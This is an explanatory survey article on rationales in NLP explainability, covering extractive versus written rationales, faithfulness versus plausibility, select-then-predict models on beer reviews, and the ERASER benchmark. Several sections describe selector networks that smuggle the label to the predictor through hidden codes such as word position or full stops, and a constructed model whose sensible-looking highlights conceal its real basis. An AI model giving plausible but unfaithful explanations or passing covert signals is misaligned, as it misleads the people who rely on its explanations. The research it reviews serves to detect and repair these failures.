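# Extractive and abstractive rationales: why explanations copied from the input came first, and whether written ones are replacing them

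## Extracted and written rationales, and the forecast of a shift

A rationale is a short text offered to justify one prediction by a language system, such as sorting a film review as hostile, judging a claim to be false or choosing an answer in an exam. The study of rationales belongs to natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science concerned with human language, and it grew as neural networks took over the field in the 2010s. A person can follow a decision tree or a list of rules step by step, but a neural network is a very large set of numbers, and its output comes without reasons.

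LIME, a tool from 2016, explains a prediction in another way, by making small changes to the input and scoring each word by its effect on the output. In *Rationalization for Explainable NLP*, a survey of the research on rationales, Gurrapu, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) object that scores and heat maps demand specialist knowledge. If a bank's program turns down a loan, a sentence might be more useful to the applicant than a column of numbers.

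The same survey divides rationales into extractive and abstractive. An extractive rationale consists only of words, spans or sentences copied from the input. The survey's example is a beer review with some words highlighted, taken from a 2016 model that selects its own evidence. An abstractive rationale is newly written free text, and it may use words and facts that are not in the input. The survey illustrates this with a multiple-choice question from CoS-E, a collection of explanations written by people. The question asks where someone preparing for a long hike puts the food, and the choices are recycling center, house and backpack. The rationale is "a backpack is used to carry food and supplies". The words "backpack" and "food" both appear in the question and its answer choices, but the fact that connects them does not, so highlighting the input could not supply it.

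*From outputs to insights* (Mendez Guzman, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2024) keeps the same two kinds, but other surveys divide explanations slightly differently. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three sources of explanations: the input, an outside store of knowledge, and a language model that generates them. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) separates highlights from free-text explanations and adds a third class, structured explanations, which people write under constraints. This class is useful for datasets such as WorldTree, a set of school science questions. Each WorldTree explanation links about six facts from a stock of sentences that were written once and are reused across explanations.

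### Faithfulness and plausibility

Readers want at least two things from a rationale, faithfulness and plausibility, which are easy to confuse. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people.

An invented example shows the difference between plausibility and faithfulness. Suppose a program sorts hotel reviews into favourable and unfavourable. One island hotel in its training data was dreadful, and nearly every review of it mentioned the ferry, so the program now marks down any review containing the word "ferry" and ignores everything else. It labels the review "The room smelled of damp. We took the early ferry home" as unfavourable. Highlighting "smelled of damp" as the rationale would convince readers, but it would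 be unfaithful because those words had no effect on the output. Highlighting "ferry" would be faithful because that word determined the output, but it would be implausible because most readers would take it for a fault in the highlighter.

Both highlights are extractive, but written rationales can go wrong in the same way. "The guest complains of damp" is the plausible one, and "The review mentions a ferry" is the faithful one. Copying from the input guarantees that the quoted words appear there, but not that the model used them.

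Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap between plausibility and faithfulness with a written rationale, produced by a separate component that is trained on human explanations to explain the main model's decisions. The component learns what people find convincing, but nothing in its training ties it to the main model's computation. They also imagine a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case, because it gives the judge unwarranted confidence in the prediction. A follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

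Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against measuring faithfulness by asking people to judge it, or by checking whether explanations help people perform better. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights don't explain how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg also think that models described as "inherently interpretable" still have to be tested for faithfulness.

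Some researchers were not aiming at faithfulness. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, trained a program to comment on the moves of an agent playing the arcade game Frogger. They define rationalization as explaining a behaviour as if a human had performed it, and say that the result need not reflect the true decision process. Gurrapu and colleagues include this study in their survey but write that reading a rationale reveals the model's decision-making, so the same word is used both for explanations that are supposed to show how a model decided and for ones that need not.

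### The argument from summarization

Gurrapu and colleagues found far more research on extractive rationales than on abstractive ones. They looked for the reason in a neighbouring field, automatic text summarization, where a system can also copy sentences from a document or write new ones. Their argument can be laid out in the following steps.

1. Extractive summarization was simple and reliable, so for decades researchers concentrated on it.
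2. Abstractive summarization needed programs that could generate text reliably. It remained in its infancy from the 2000s to the early 2010s.
3. Extracting a rationale resembles extracting a summary, since both tasks discard what is irrelevant and keep what scores highest. Researchers interested in rationales could therefore build on a large stock of extractive techniques.
4. Extractive summarization then stopped improving. The Transformer, a neural network design from 2017, led to much stronger language models, a summarizer built on one of them beat most older systems in 2019, and research moved gradually from copying to writing.
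5. Rationalization should therefore follow a similar trend.

Gurrapu and colleagues caution that summarization methods "should purely be used for inspiration", because applying them unchanged would not give reliable explanations of a model. A rationale also has to be faithful and plausible, and producing it should not make the model worse at its task. They add that extracted sentences are insufficient because people need context and a coherent explanation.

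That caveat is more important than its placement suggests. A judge can check a summary against the document, but a rationale describes a computation, and there is no readable version of that computation to check it against. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it. Better text generation clearly makes rationales more fluent and probably more plausible, but steps 1 to 4 do not address whether it makes them more faithful.

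Step 3 is also weaker than it looks. It shows that rationale researchers could have borrowed from summarization, but the survey names no method that they did borrow. The survey takes the terms "extractive" and "abstractive" from summarization and cites a review of that field for the division, so some of the resemblance comes from the shared vocabulary. Its history of rationales begins outside summarization, with a 2007 study in which annotators marked the passages in film reviews that supported their verdicts. The main aim was to train a more accurate classifier, using the marks as hints, rather than to produce explanations. Highlights are the natural format for that purpose because they show the learning program which parts of the input matter and take the annotator little extra effort, so researchers didn't need an example from summarization to arrive at them.

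Step 5 is a vague forecast. It gives no date and doesn't specify whether following the trend would mean more papers, better scores or wider use. It also comes with a recommendation, as the survey ends the discussion by urging more work on abstractive techniques.

### What the count of papers can support

The claim that extraction dominated rests on 33 papers discussed in detail in a survey by Gurrapu and colleagues. They searched for peer-reviewed work from 2007 to early 2022 under terms such as "rationalization", "explanation" and "justification", dropped papers in which rationales were not central, and chose the 33 to illustrate the main approaches to each task. Their tables label 27 of these extractive and 6 abstractive, but a sample chosen this way is weak evidence about the field as a whole. The survey defines the two labels but gives no other rule for assigning them, and several look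 wrong.

The survey's clearest error is listing the algebra study by Ling and colleagues, *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017), as extractive. The study introduced about 100,000 word problems with written solutions, and a model that generates such solutions step by step before it gives an answer. One problem asks for the probability of drawing two kings from a pack of 52 cards. Its solution uses the number 1,326, the count of possible pairs, which appears in neither the question nor the answer options. The model can copy words and numbers from the question, but it mostly writes and calculates. Wiegreffe and Marasović classify the dataset as free text.

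The Frogger study has the same label and the same problem. Its program translates the state of the game into new English sentences, and a game state contains no sentences to copy. In *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (Das and Chernova, 2020), the input is a chess position. The algorithm puts the factors that weigh most in a chess engine's evaluation of a move into scripted sentences, which is rigid writing but not extraction. In *Towards Explainable NLP*, Liu, Yin and Wang (2018) generate short comments on a product from a long review of it, and they themselves call these comments "abstractive".

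Two more papers fit neither category. The model in *Cognitive Visual Commonsense Reasoning Using Dynamic Working Memory* (2021) looks at a picture, answers a question about it and then picks a reason from a list of candidates. In one example it correctly answers that people are preparing to run from a fire but picks the wrong reason. The system in *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* (Majumder, Camburu and colleagues, 2021) produces both kinds of rationale. It selects words from the input, uses them to look up background knowledge, writes an explanation from what it finds, and predicts an answer from the explanation and the input together. On a task of spotting which of two sentences defies common sense, human judges fully accepted 72.6% of the written explanations, but only 43.4% when the selecting step was removed. Extraction improved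 the written explanations here, which counts against any account in which one method replaces the other.

Moving the algebra, Frogger, chess and product-review studies to the abstractive side, and leaving out the two that fit neither, gives 21 extractive papers and 10 abstractive. A stricter count could also drop LIME from the extractive papers, since the survey's introduction presents it as the sort of technique that rationales improve upon, and two science question sets from the abstractive ones, since Wiegreffe and Marasović would class them as structured. Extractive papers still outnumber abstractive ones under any reasonable sorting, but the ratio is nearer two to one.

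The earliest written rationales in the corrected list, for algebra and for Frogger, date from 2017, the year the Transformer appeared, and both came from older recurrent networks. Six of the ten abstractive papers list no Transformer. So researchers did not wait for good text generation before trying written rationales. The early results were often poor, though, which gives the survey's account some support. Liu and colleagues' generated comments scored at best 2.9 out of 100 on BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a human reference, in this case sequences of up to four words.

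The survey's most recent papers fit the forecast less well. By the survey's labels, its newest abstractive paper is from 2020, while nine extractive papers are from 2021 and one is from 2022. Strong language models were available by then, but this sample contains no sign of a shift towards written rationales, unless one counts the mixed system of Majumder and colleagues.

The task seems to matter at least as much as the year. All three of the survey's papers on natural language inference, where a system decides whether one sentence follows from another, are abstractive, while all five on sentiment analysis are extractive. A review that calls a beer sour contains the evidence for its sentiment, whereas an inference often depends on common knowledge that neither sentence states. Wiegreffe and Marasović give this as the reason free text suits reasoning tasks. Their inventory of datasets looks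 quite different from the survey's count of papers. Of its 65 entries in early 2021, 24 contain highlights, 27 free text and 14 structured explanations. Ten of the free-text sets involve images or video, where there may be little text to highlight. Even so, people had been collecting written explanations on a large scale while most of the methods in the survey were still extractive.

The survey's window closed in early 2022, just as chain-of-thought prompting appeared. In this practice, a language model writes out reasoning steps before its answer. Later counts of papers on "rationales" may miss the work that followed. Mendez Guzman and colleagues collected 88 publications on rationales for text classification from 2007 to 2023. The yearly number peaked in 2021 and fell to 13 by 2023, while publications on explainable AI in general kept rising. Interest in rationales may have cooled, or the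 work may have continued under other names, and a keyword search cannot show which. The conclusion of *From outputs to insights* gives each kind of rationale a use and does not predict that one will replace the other. It recommends extraction where a reader must be able to trace a decision to its source, as in law, and writing where wider context matters, but warns that written rationales may contain false statements.

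The cases bear on two questions. The first is why extraction took an early lead. The survey attributes it to weak text generation, but the tasks researchers chose, the ease of highlighting and the wish for testable explanations could also explain it, and more than one of these explanations may be right. The second is whether the analogy with summarization holds once language models write well. For it to hold, written rationales would have to become common and also be at least as good as extracted ones at telling a reader why the model gave its answer, which is the purpose of a rationale.

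## Beer reviews: models that select their own evidence

Labelling examples for a text classifier is slow, so Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, used the film-review highlights to get more out of each example.

They used 2,000 film reviews, half favourable and half unfavourable. One author went through 1,800 of them and highlighted the words that would persuade someone to see or avoid the film, an average of between eight and nine passages per review.

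To train on the highlights, Zaidan and colleagues made a copy of the review for each highlighted passage, with that passage deleted. They then required the classifier to be more confident about the original than about the copy, by at least a fixed margin. Their classifier, a support vector machine, gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review, so this requirement puts more weight on the words in the deleted passage. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. When only half of those reviews had highlights, accuracy still reached 91.7%.

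In a timing test with four annotators, marking the evidence roughly doubled the time per review for three and more than quadrupled it for the fourth. The annotators also disagreed about what some of the evidence meant. One marked "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as evidence for a favourable verdict, and another marked part of the same passage as evidence for an unfavourable one.

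The finished classifier took a whole review as input and output a label with no explanation. Training on the highlighted passages alone gave lower accuracy than training on reviews with those passages removed. The test reviews were complete, which disadvantaged a classifier trained only on highlights, but the result still suggests that a lot of useful evidence lay outside what a careful reader had marked.

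### How the beer-review model works

Nine years later, *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) made the highlight an output of the model. Its main data came from BeerAdvocate, a website where users review beers and give separate star ratings for appearance, smell, palate and taste, plus an overall score. The collection has about 1.5 million reviews, averaging 145 words each. The model has to predict a rating from the review and show which words the prediction is based on. In one example, the reviewer gave the beer five stars for appearance, and the rationale is "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

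The model consists of two neural networks, which Lei and colleagues call the generator and the encoder. The names selector and predictor, common in later papers, are clearer because the generator doesn't write any text. Models with this structure are called select-then-predict models.

The selector reads the whole review in both directions and gives each word a probability of being kept. It then randomly keeps or drops each word according to those probabilities. The simpler version makes each decision independently. A recurrent version takes earlier decisions into account, which makes it easier to keep whole phrases. The predictor receives only the kept words and turns them into a rating between 0 and 1.

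Training tries to make the following cost as small as possible:

cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (number of words kept) + λ₂ × (number of switches between keeping and dropping)

The first term makes the kept words sufficient for the prediction. The second makes the rationale short, and the third discourages scattered words. Lei and colleagues set λ₁ between 0.0002 and 0.0004 for the beer reviews, and λ₂ to twice λ₁.

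Suppose that a review has ten words, that λ₁ is 0.0003, and that the selector keeps the third, fourth and fifth words. The penalty for three words and two switches is 0.0021. Keeping the third, sixth and ninth words instead takes six switches and raises the penalty to 0.0045. A prediction that is half a star out adds 0.01 to the loss. Choosing scattered words therefore lowers the total loss only if it makes the prediction noticeably better.

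Minimising this cost is difficult because neural networks normally learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would change the cost and adjusts the parameters accordingly. Wu (2022), in *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing*, explains why this fails for all-or-nothing choices such as keeping or dropping a word. A tiny change in a word's score almost always doesn't change the choice, so the slope is zero, and the slope is undefined at the point where the choice flips. Wu groups the workarounds into methods that replace the true slope with an invented one, methods that soften the choice so that a word can be partly kept, and methods that rely on sampling.

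Lei and colleagues sampled. A review of average length has 2¹⁴⁵ possible selections, or about 4 × 10⁴³, so nobody could compute the cost of all of them. Their program draws a few selections for each review, computes the cost of each, and changes the selector so that expensive selections become less probable relative to cheap ones. In symbols, the gradient for the selector is the average over the sampled selections z of

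cost(z) × ∂ log p(z | x) / ∂θ

where x is the review, p(z | x) is the probability that the selector gives to z, and θ stands for the selector's parameters. The predictor learns from the same samples in the ordinary way. At no point does either network see a highlight made by a person.

### What the selections looked like

Reviewers who like the look of a beer tend to like everything else about it, and the correlation between two ratings averages 63.5%. A model could therefore predict the appearance rating quite well from praise of the taste. To reduce this problem before training, Lei and colleagues selected a separate subset for each aspect, made up of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews in which the ratings diverged. They dropped taste because its ratings still tracked the overall score too closely.

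Lei and colleagues used 994 test reviews in which people had marked which aspect each sentence was about. Precision here is the share of selected words that fall in a sentence about the right aspect. The recurrent selector kept 14% of the words for appearance and 7% each for smell and palate. They compared it with a support vector machine, which picked the words and word pairs with the highest weights, and with an attention model, a network that gives every word a weight and can therefore rank them.

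| Precision of the selected words | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent selector | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |
| Attention model | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Support vector machine | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |

The predictions were nearly as accurate as those of a network given the full text. The results are strong, but the precision score is lenient. Any selected word counts as correct if it comes from a sentence on the right topic, so "the" counts as much as "pleasant". The score also measures agreement with people, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

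The second task used AskUbuntu, a forum for users of the Ubuntu operating system. The model had to rank 20 questions by their similarity to a given question. The measure, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the relevant questions rank nearer the top. Ranking by the full body of the question scored 53.0. The recurrent selector scored 54.6 with about 12% of the text and 55.6 with about a third of it, so dropping words helped a little. Question titles, which people had written as short summaries, scored higher still, at 60.0. Some of the selected fragments were error messages, which rarely appear in titles but help find someone with the same problem.

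### Why these models copy

Lei and colleagues limit themselves to extractive rationales without arguing for the choice. They say, however, that in most practical applications a model must learn to produce rationales without seeing examples of them. This assumption strongly favours copying from the input.

If the selector were replaced by a network that writes its own text, trained with the same kind of objective, any short string from which the predictor could recover the rating would do well. "Five stars" would be ideal, and "qqq" would be just as good once the predictor had learned what it stood for. Training on ratings doesn't reward English sentences, let alone reasons. To learn to write reasons, a network needs examples written by people, and large collections such as e-SNLI and CoS-E did not yet exist. The beer reviews already came with ratings, and a selector trained only on those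 ratings still produces text that the reviewer wrote.

Copying also makes it clear exactly which words from the review the predictor had available, because it sees only the selected ones. A predictor could also work from a written rationale alone, but a model that had read the review could simply write the verdict ("the reviewer loved it"). The predictor could then repeat that verdict but would have no evidence to weigh.

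Extraction also has fewer possibilities to search than writing does. A 20-word input has 2²⁰ subsets, about a million, while ten words from a vocabulary of 30,000 can form 30,000¹⁰ sequences, about 6 × 10⁴⁴. The advantage is much smaller for a 145-word beer review, which has about 4 × 10⁴³ subsets, but the penalties for length and scatter restore most of it. There are about 8 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose ten words from 145, and only 136 if the words must be consecutive. A good language model can also narrow the search for written rationales, since nearly all of the 6 × 10⁴⁴ sequences are gibberish that it would hardly ever produce.

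Only the last of these reasons has much to do with weak text generation, which Gurrapu and colleagues blame for extraction's early lead. Even a model that wrote fluently in 2016 could not have learned from star ratings what a reason looks like. Lei and colleagues sometimes call the selected words a summary, but they compare their model with other classifiers and take no method from summarization.

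### Are selected rationales faithful by construction?

The design seems to ensure that the rationale is faithful, meaning that the prediction rests on it, because the predictor receives only the selected words and no other word can have affected its output. LIME and similar tools, which probe a finished model from outside, can't provide this assurance. Dai and Goebel (2026) still make this argument in *Learn from A Rationalist*, writing that the design guarantees faithful rationales.

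The argument holds for the predictor, but it leaves out the selector, which receives the entire input. Suppose we rebuild the hotel program that marks down any review containing the word "ferry" so that it has two parts. The selector finds "ferry" in the review and passes on "smelled of damp", because that phrase reliably makes the predictor answer "unfavourable". The predictor receives only those three words, and readers would find them convincing, but the word "ferry" still determined the label. A hotel owner who wanted to dispute the label would argue about the damp without learning that "ferry" was the cause. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg call this kind of failure the dominant selector.

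A selector can even pass its answer to the predictor without using the meaning of the words. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) gives a minimal example in which the selector keeps only the first word of a negative text and only the last word of a positive one. The predictor can then learn to identify the label from the word's position alone. The one-word rationale is enough for a perfect prediction but explains nothing. Training doesn't prevent such codes, because the objective rewards both networks for accurate predictions from few words, which a code provides.

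Yu and colleagues call this degeneration, and they found signs of it in the model of Lei and colleagues. When they trained that model to classify short descriptions of a beer's appearance as positive or negative, it tended to select colour words. From a positive description that mentioned a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing" (the foam left on the glass), it selected only "dark-brown/black color". Most of the descriptions begin with a colour, so the selector could use some colours to signal positive and others to signal negative. The model's accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a model that read the full text.

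This evidence is only suggestive, since some drinkers may really prefer dark beer. But the low accuracy fits the suspicion, because a code that works on the training reviews may not work on new ones. The problem seems to depend on the task. When Yu and colleagues trained the same model to predict exact ratings, as in the original study, 90.1% of the selected words came from the right sentences. They think exact ratings guide the selector better than a choice between two labels.

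Two of their other experiments show the trade-off more clearly. In the first, they added a component to the selector that predicts the label from the full text before any words are selected. With 10% of the words selected, accuracy rose from 82.1% to 87.1%, close to the 87.6% achieved with the full text, but precision fell from 86.1% to 68.4%. A selector that has already predicted the label can do well by passing on that prediction through its selection, so it matters less which words it selects.

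In the second, they added a third network to predict the label from the words left over. Training penalises the selector whenever this network does well. If the selector sends only a first or last word, all the real evidence stays behind and the third network can use it. This change brought precision back to 85.7% and lowered accuracy by about one point. It was meant to enforce comprehensiveness, the requirement that a rationale leave no useful evidence behind, which later became one of the standard scores for rationales. In a small test, people who saw only the leftover words guessed the sentiment correctly 63.5% of the time for the original model and 58.0% for the repaired one, where 50% would mean that no evidence remained.

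*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) argues that this repair is not enough. The selector can pass on all the real evidence and add the first word or two of the text as a code. The third network then finds nothing useful in the remaining text, and the predictor uses the code, but the rationale looks sound because it contains the real evidence.

### Testing for hidden codes

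Jacovi and Goldberg looked for codes of this kind in three select-then-predict models. They trained a separate network to predict each model's decision from only the pattern of kept and dropped positions, without the words. If the models relied only on what the selected words mean, one might expect accuracy near chance. For Lei and colleagues' model on film reviews, the network was right 69.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For news articles in four categories, it was right 41.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

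They also counted commas, dashes, capital letters and similar features in the selected text. On film reviews, these counts predicted the model's decision 57.8% of the time, compared with 51.2% for the same counts from the full text. Selecting the text had therefore made the counts more informative about the decision.

As Jacovi and Goldberg say, this doesn't prove that the predictors used such signals. Critics may also put praise and blame in different places, which would explain part of the result, because even a selector that sends no such signals would then produce different patterns for the two. One of the three models, FRESH, gives some indication of how much comes from joint training. It trains its selector and predictor separately, so they can't adapt to each other, and on film reviews the pattern alone predicted its decisions only 54.2% of the time.

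Zheng and colleagues argue more generally that the bottleneck adds no interpretability of its own when both networks are flexible enough. They build a counterexample in three stages.

1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts. Nobody can see how it reaches its verdicts.
2. Build a selector that runs this classifier and keeps the first word if the verdict is positive, or the first two words if it is negative. Train a predictor to read the code. The combined model is about as accurate as the ordinary classifier.
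3. Make the code harder to notice. The selector now keeps the three most positive words when the hidden verdict is positive and the three most negative words when it is negative. Finally, train a single neural network to imitate this selector.

The result looks like any other select-then-predict model and its highlights look sensible, but it is just as opaque as the first-stage classifier, which still makes every decision. Zheng and colleagues conclude that accepting a rationale without knowing why the selector chose it is no different from accepting a prediction with no explanation. The first repair by Yu and colleagues explicitly has the same structure, since it puts a full-text classifier inside the selector.

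The counterexample proves that such a model is possible, but not that training produces one. Zheng and colleagues tested trained models by replacing single words in film-review sentences with harmless alternatives, such as "story" with "narrative", and keeping only the cases in which the prediction stayed the same. The rationale changed in 33.5% of the cases for one model and 22.6% for the other. In the first model, the more accurate one, over 70% of the changes affected words other than the one replaced. Zheng and colleagues then showed ten of a model's selections to graduate students who knew machine learning, and asked them to match further selections to the original or the altered sentence. The students got 45 of 80 right, about the same as guessing.

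The instability is real, but it's weaker evidence than the counterexample. A sentence often contains several phrases that would each justify the verdict, so a selector that switches between them is unreliable but not necessarily misleading. The student result matters more for judging whether rationales serve their purpose. If trained people can't predict what a selector will pick after one harmless change, they haven't learned much from its rationales about how it works.

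The two groups of critics recommend opposite remedies. Jacovi and Goldberg would have the model predict from the full text before selecting words that support the decision, then check that it gives the same answer from those words alone. Readers could then take the highlight only as evidence for a decision already made, and accuracy would not suffer. Zheng and colleagues want the rationale to come before the prediction. They object that a model trained on whole sentences may behave arbitrarily on fragments, so the check may prove little. They want researchers to study the selector itself, though they know of no standard method for doing so.

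### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

These problems don't necessarily fade as networks improve, because a stronger selector is also better at working out the answer on its own. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023) reports that powerful selectors typically make rationales less plausible, and tries to counter this by adding noise to the selected text before it reaches the predictor.

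Published results for beer appearance, with about 10% of the words selected, also cast doubt on the idea that better predictions come from better evidence. Researchers now usually score the overlap with human highlights by F1, which combines the share of selected words that people also marked with the share of human-marked words that the model selected. With small recurrent networks, the design of Lei and colleagues reached 79.7% accuracy and an F1 of 48.8. With BERT, a Transformer pretrained on large amounts of text, accuracy was 91.5% but F1 was only 25.2. The numbers come from different experiments, and BERT versions are sensitive to their training settings, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

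*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) explains how a selector can create a false cue in data that contained none. Full stops are about equally common in positive and negative reviews, so they don't help predict the label. But if the selector happens to keep full stops more often from positive reviews early in training, a full stop among the selected fragments indicates a positive review, and the predictor learns this. The selector then scores better by sending full stops from positive reviews, which strengthens the association. The paper shows a model that selected a single full stop as its rationale for a positive verdict on a beer's appearance.

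To show how little the predictor needs, they trained a selector to keep about 10% of the words but gave it no reward for accuracy, so its choices were essentially random. The predictor still reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full texts got only about 58% on the same fragments, so they contained little real sentiment. The first predictor did much worse on new reviews, and some of its success was probably memorising. This is worrying because the selector is normally trained using the predictor's performance on the training reviews.

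Their fix adds an attacker, a network that looks for fragments that will make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review and cause a wrong prediction. Training then teaches the predictor to output 50/50 for such fragments. The predictor should keep most of its confidence in genuine evidence, because praise is more common in positive reviews than in negative ones. F1 rose from 48.8 to 57.8 for beer appearance, with about 10% of the words selected, and from 33.5 to 47.1 for hotel service.

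*Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from the same group, changes the selector's training objective. Most select-then-predict models look for the words that have the most mutual information with the label, meaning the words that most reduce uncertainty about it. In practice, this means rewarding the selector for accurate predictions. But the reward for finding more evidence shrinks once the selector has found some. For example, a comment on a meal might contain both "The food is very delicious" and "I like it very much". Either phrase shows that the comment is positive, so a selector that has found one gains almost nothing by finding the other. If R₁ and R₂ are the two phrases and Y is the label, the reward for the second phrase is I(Y; R₂ | R₁), the information it adds once the first is known. This can be much smaller than I(Y; R₂), the information it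 carries alone.

The effect appears in real reviews too. Liu and colleagues took passages that people had highlighted, replaced some of the words with random ones from the same review, and fed the mixtures to a trained predictor. Once about 60% of the words in a passage were the original ones, restoring more of them improved the prediction only slowly.

They therefore reward the selector instead for maximizing the norm, or overall magnitude, of the long list of numbers that the predictor computes from the selected words. They reason that a trained network responds strongly to input that resembles what it has learned to use and weakly to noise. The norm keeps growing as more genuine evidence is selected, so this objective rewards finding all of it. With it, F1 rose from 66.5 to 72.7 for beer appearance and from 35.6 to 39.8 for hotel cleanliness. Using both objectives together gave 75.2 and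 40.4. Both papers from 2025 also compare their small models with Llama 3.1 8B, a modest open language model from 2024, and report selections of about equal quality.

These scores measure agreement with people, and it's unclear how much they reveal about hidden codes. The norm reflects whatever the predictor has learned to use, so if that includes full stops, they may well produce a large norm. The attacker addresses false cues more directly, but it can only catch the ones it finds.

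Both 2025 papers also state their aim as explaining the link between a text and its label in the data, whichever model makes the prediction. Agreement with human highlights is a sensible measure for that aim, but a rationale could score well on it and still be a poor account of how a particular model reached its answer.

Dai and Goebel take nearly the opposite view of what to measure. Suppose a model diagnoses cancer from radiology reports and selects the name of the hospital as its rationale. Dai and Goebel call this a good rationale, even though a doctor would call it a bad reason, because it lets the reader see that the training data is biased and that the diagnosis shouldn't be relied on. They therefore ignore human highlights and score a model by its accuracy when it may use only a fixed share of the input.

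In a select-then-predict model, the selector needs a competent predictor to learn which words matter, and the predictor needs good selections to become competent. Small networks have particular trouble getting started. Dai and Goebel address this by first training a large model, the teacher, and then using it to train a smaller student, a technique called distillation. The student learns from the labels and also learns to match the teacher's predictions and its probability of keeping each word. The targets are soft early in training, so they show which words the teacher nearly kept, and they harden into definite choices as training goes on.

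On film reviews, where the models could use only about 10% of the words, distillation raised one small model's accuracy from 88.1% to 90.6% and a smaller one's from 86.3% to 89.2%. Both distilled models did better than networks of the same size that were given the whole review, which scored 88.9% and 87.7%.

A private code would also raise this measure, since it allows high accuracy from very few words. Liu, Niu and colleagues reject accuracy as a measure for that reason. Dai and Goebel concede in their limitations section that select-then-predict models can still learn covert channels, despite the guarantee described at the start of their paper. They expect distillation to help, because a student trained to copy its teacher's selections has less freedom to develop its own code. This depends on someone having validated the teacher first, since if the teacher relies on a code, every student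 would learn it.

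## ERASER: a benchmark for extracted rationales

Lei and colleagues scored their beer-review rationales by the topic of the sentences they came from. Other groups used different texts and scores, so models were hard to compare. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) offered a common benchmark by converting seven existing datasets to one format. Each example has a text, a correct label and the passages that people marked as evidence for that label.

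| Dataset | What the model has to decide | Average length | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Whether a medical trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome | 4,761 | not reported |
| BoolQ | The answer to a yes/no question about a Wikipedia article | 3,583 | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | Whether a review is favourable | 774 | 0.71 |
| FEVER | Whether a source supports or refutes a claim | 327 | 0.85 |
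| MultiRC | Whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is right | 303 | 0.73 |
| CoS-E | The answer to a multiple-choice question that needs common sense | 28 | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 16 | 0.74 |

Lengths are in tokens (words or pieces of words). The agreement figure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

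The film reviews are the ones Zaidan and colleagues used. Their highlights gave enough evidence for each verdict but not always all of it, so a model that found a good passage nobody had marked would lose points unfairly. DeYoung and colleagues therefore paid people to mark all the evidence in part of this dataset and part of BoolQ, and had doctors do the same for some of the medical articles.

CoS-E and e-SNLI also contain explanations that people wrote in their own words, but the benchmark leaves these out. For CoS-E, DeYoung and colleagues cite their focus on extractive rationales and say they include only the highlights "for now". For e-SNLI, they say only that they don't use the written explanations.

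Extracted rationales can leave out part of an explanation. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) gives an example from e-SNLI. The first sentence describes a woman standing behind a laughing child in a swing, and the second describes a young mother playing with her daughter. The second may or may not be true, so the label is neutral. The written explanation is "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother". For neutral pairs, e-SNLI's rules let people highlight words only in the second sentence, so they could mark "mother" and "daughter" but not the "woman" and "child" that the explanation compares them with.

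### How the scores work

ERASER's first group of scores measures overlap with the human highlights. Suppose a person marks six consecutive words and a model marks five, four of them inside the person's passage. Precision is 4/5, recall is 4/6, and F1, which combines them, is 0.73. A second score divides the number of words both marked by the number either marked, here 4/7, or 0.57. The benchmark counts a passage as found if this ratio is above 0.5. A third score is for models that give every word an importance score instead of choosing a few, and it is higher when the human-marked words rank near the top.

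Overlap with human rationales measures plausibility, as the precision scores for the beer reviews do. It would measure faithfulness only if models reasoned as people do, and *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) points out that nobody would need explanations if that were true.

DeYoung and colleagues propose two scores for faithfulness, both based on deletion. Each starts from the probability the model gives to its predicted label.

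comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the rationale)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale alone)

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.90 that a review is unfavourable. With the rationale deleted, the probability falls to 0.40, and with only the rationale it is 0.85. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because deleting it lowers the probability a lot, and low sufficiency, because the rationale alone gives nearly the same probability as the full review. Many people find this confusing, and several later papers reverse the sign of sufficiency.

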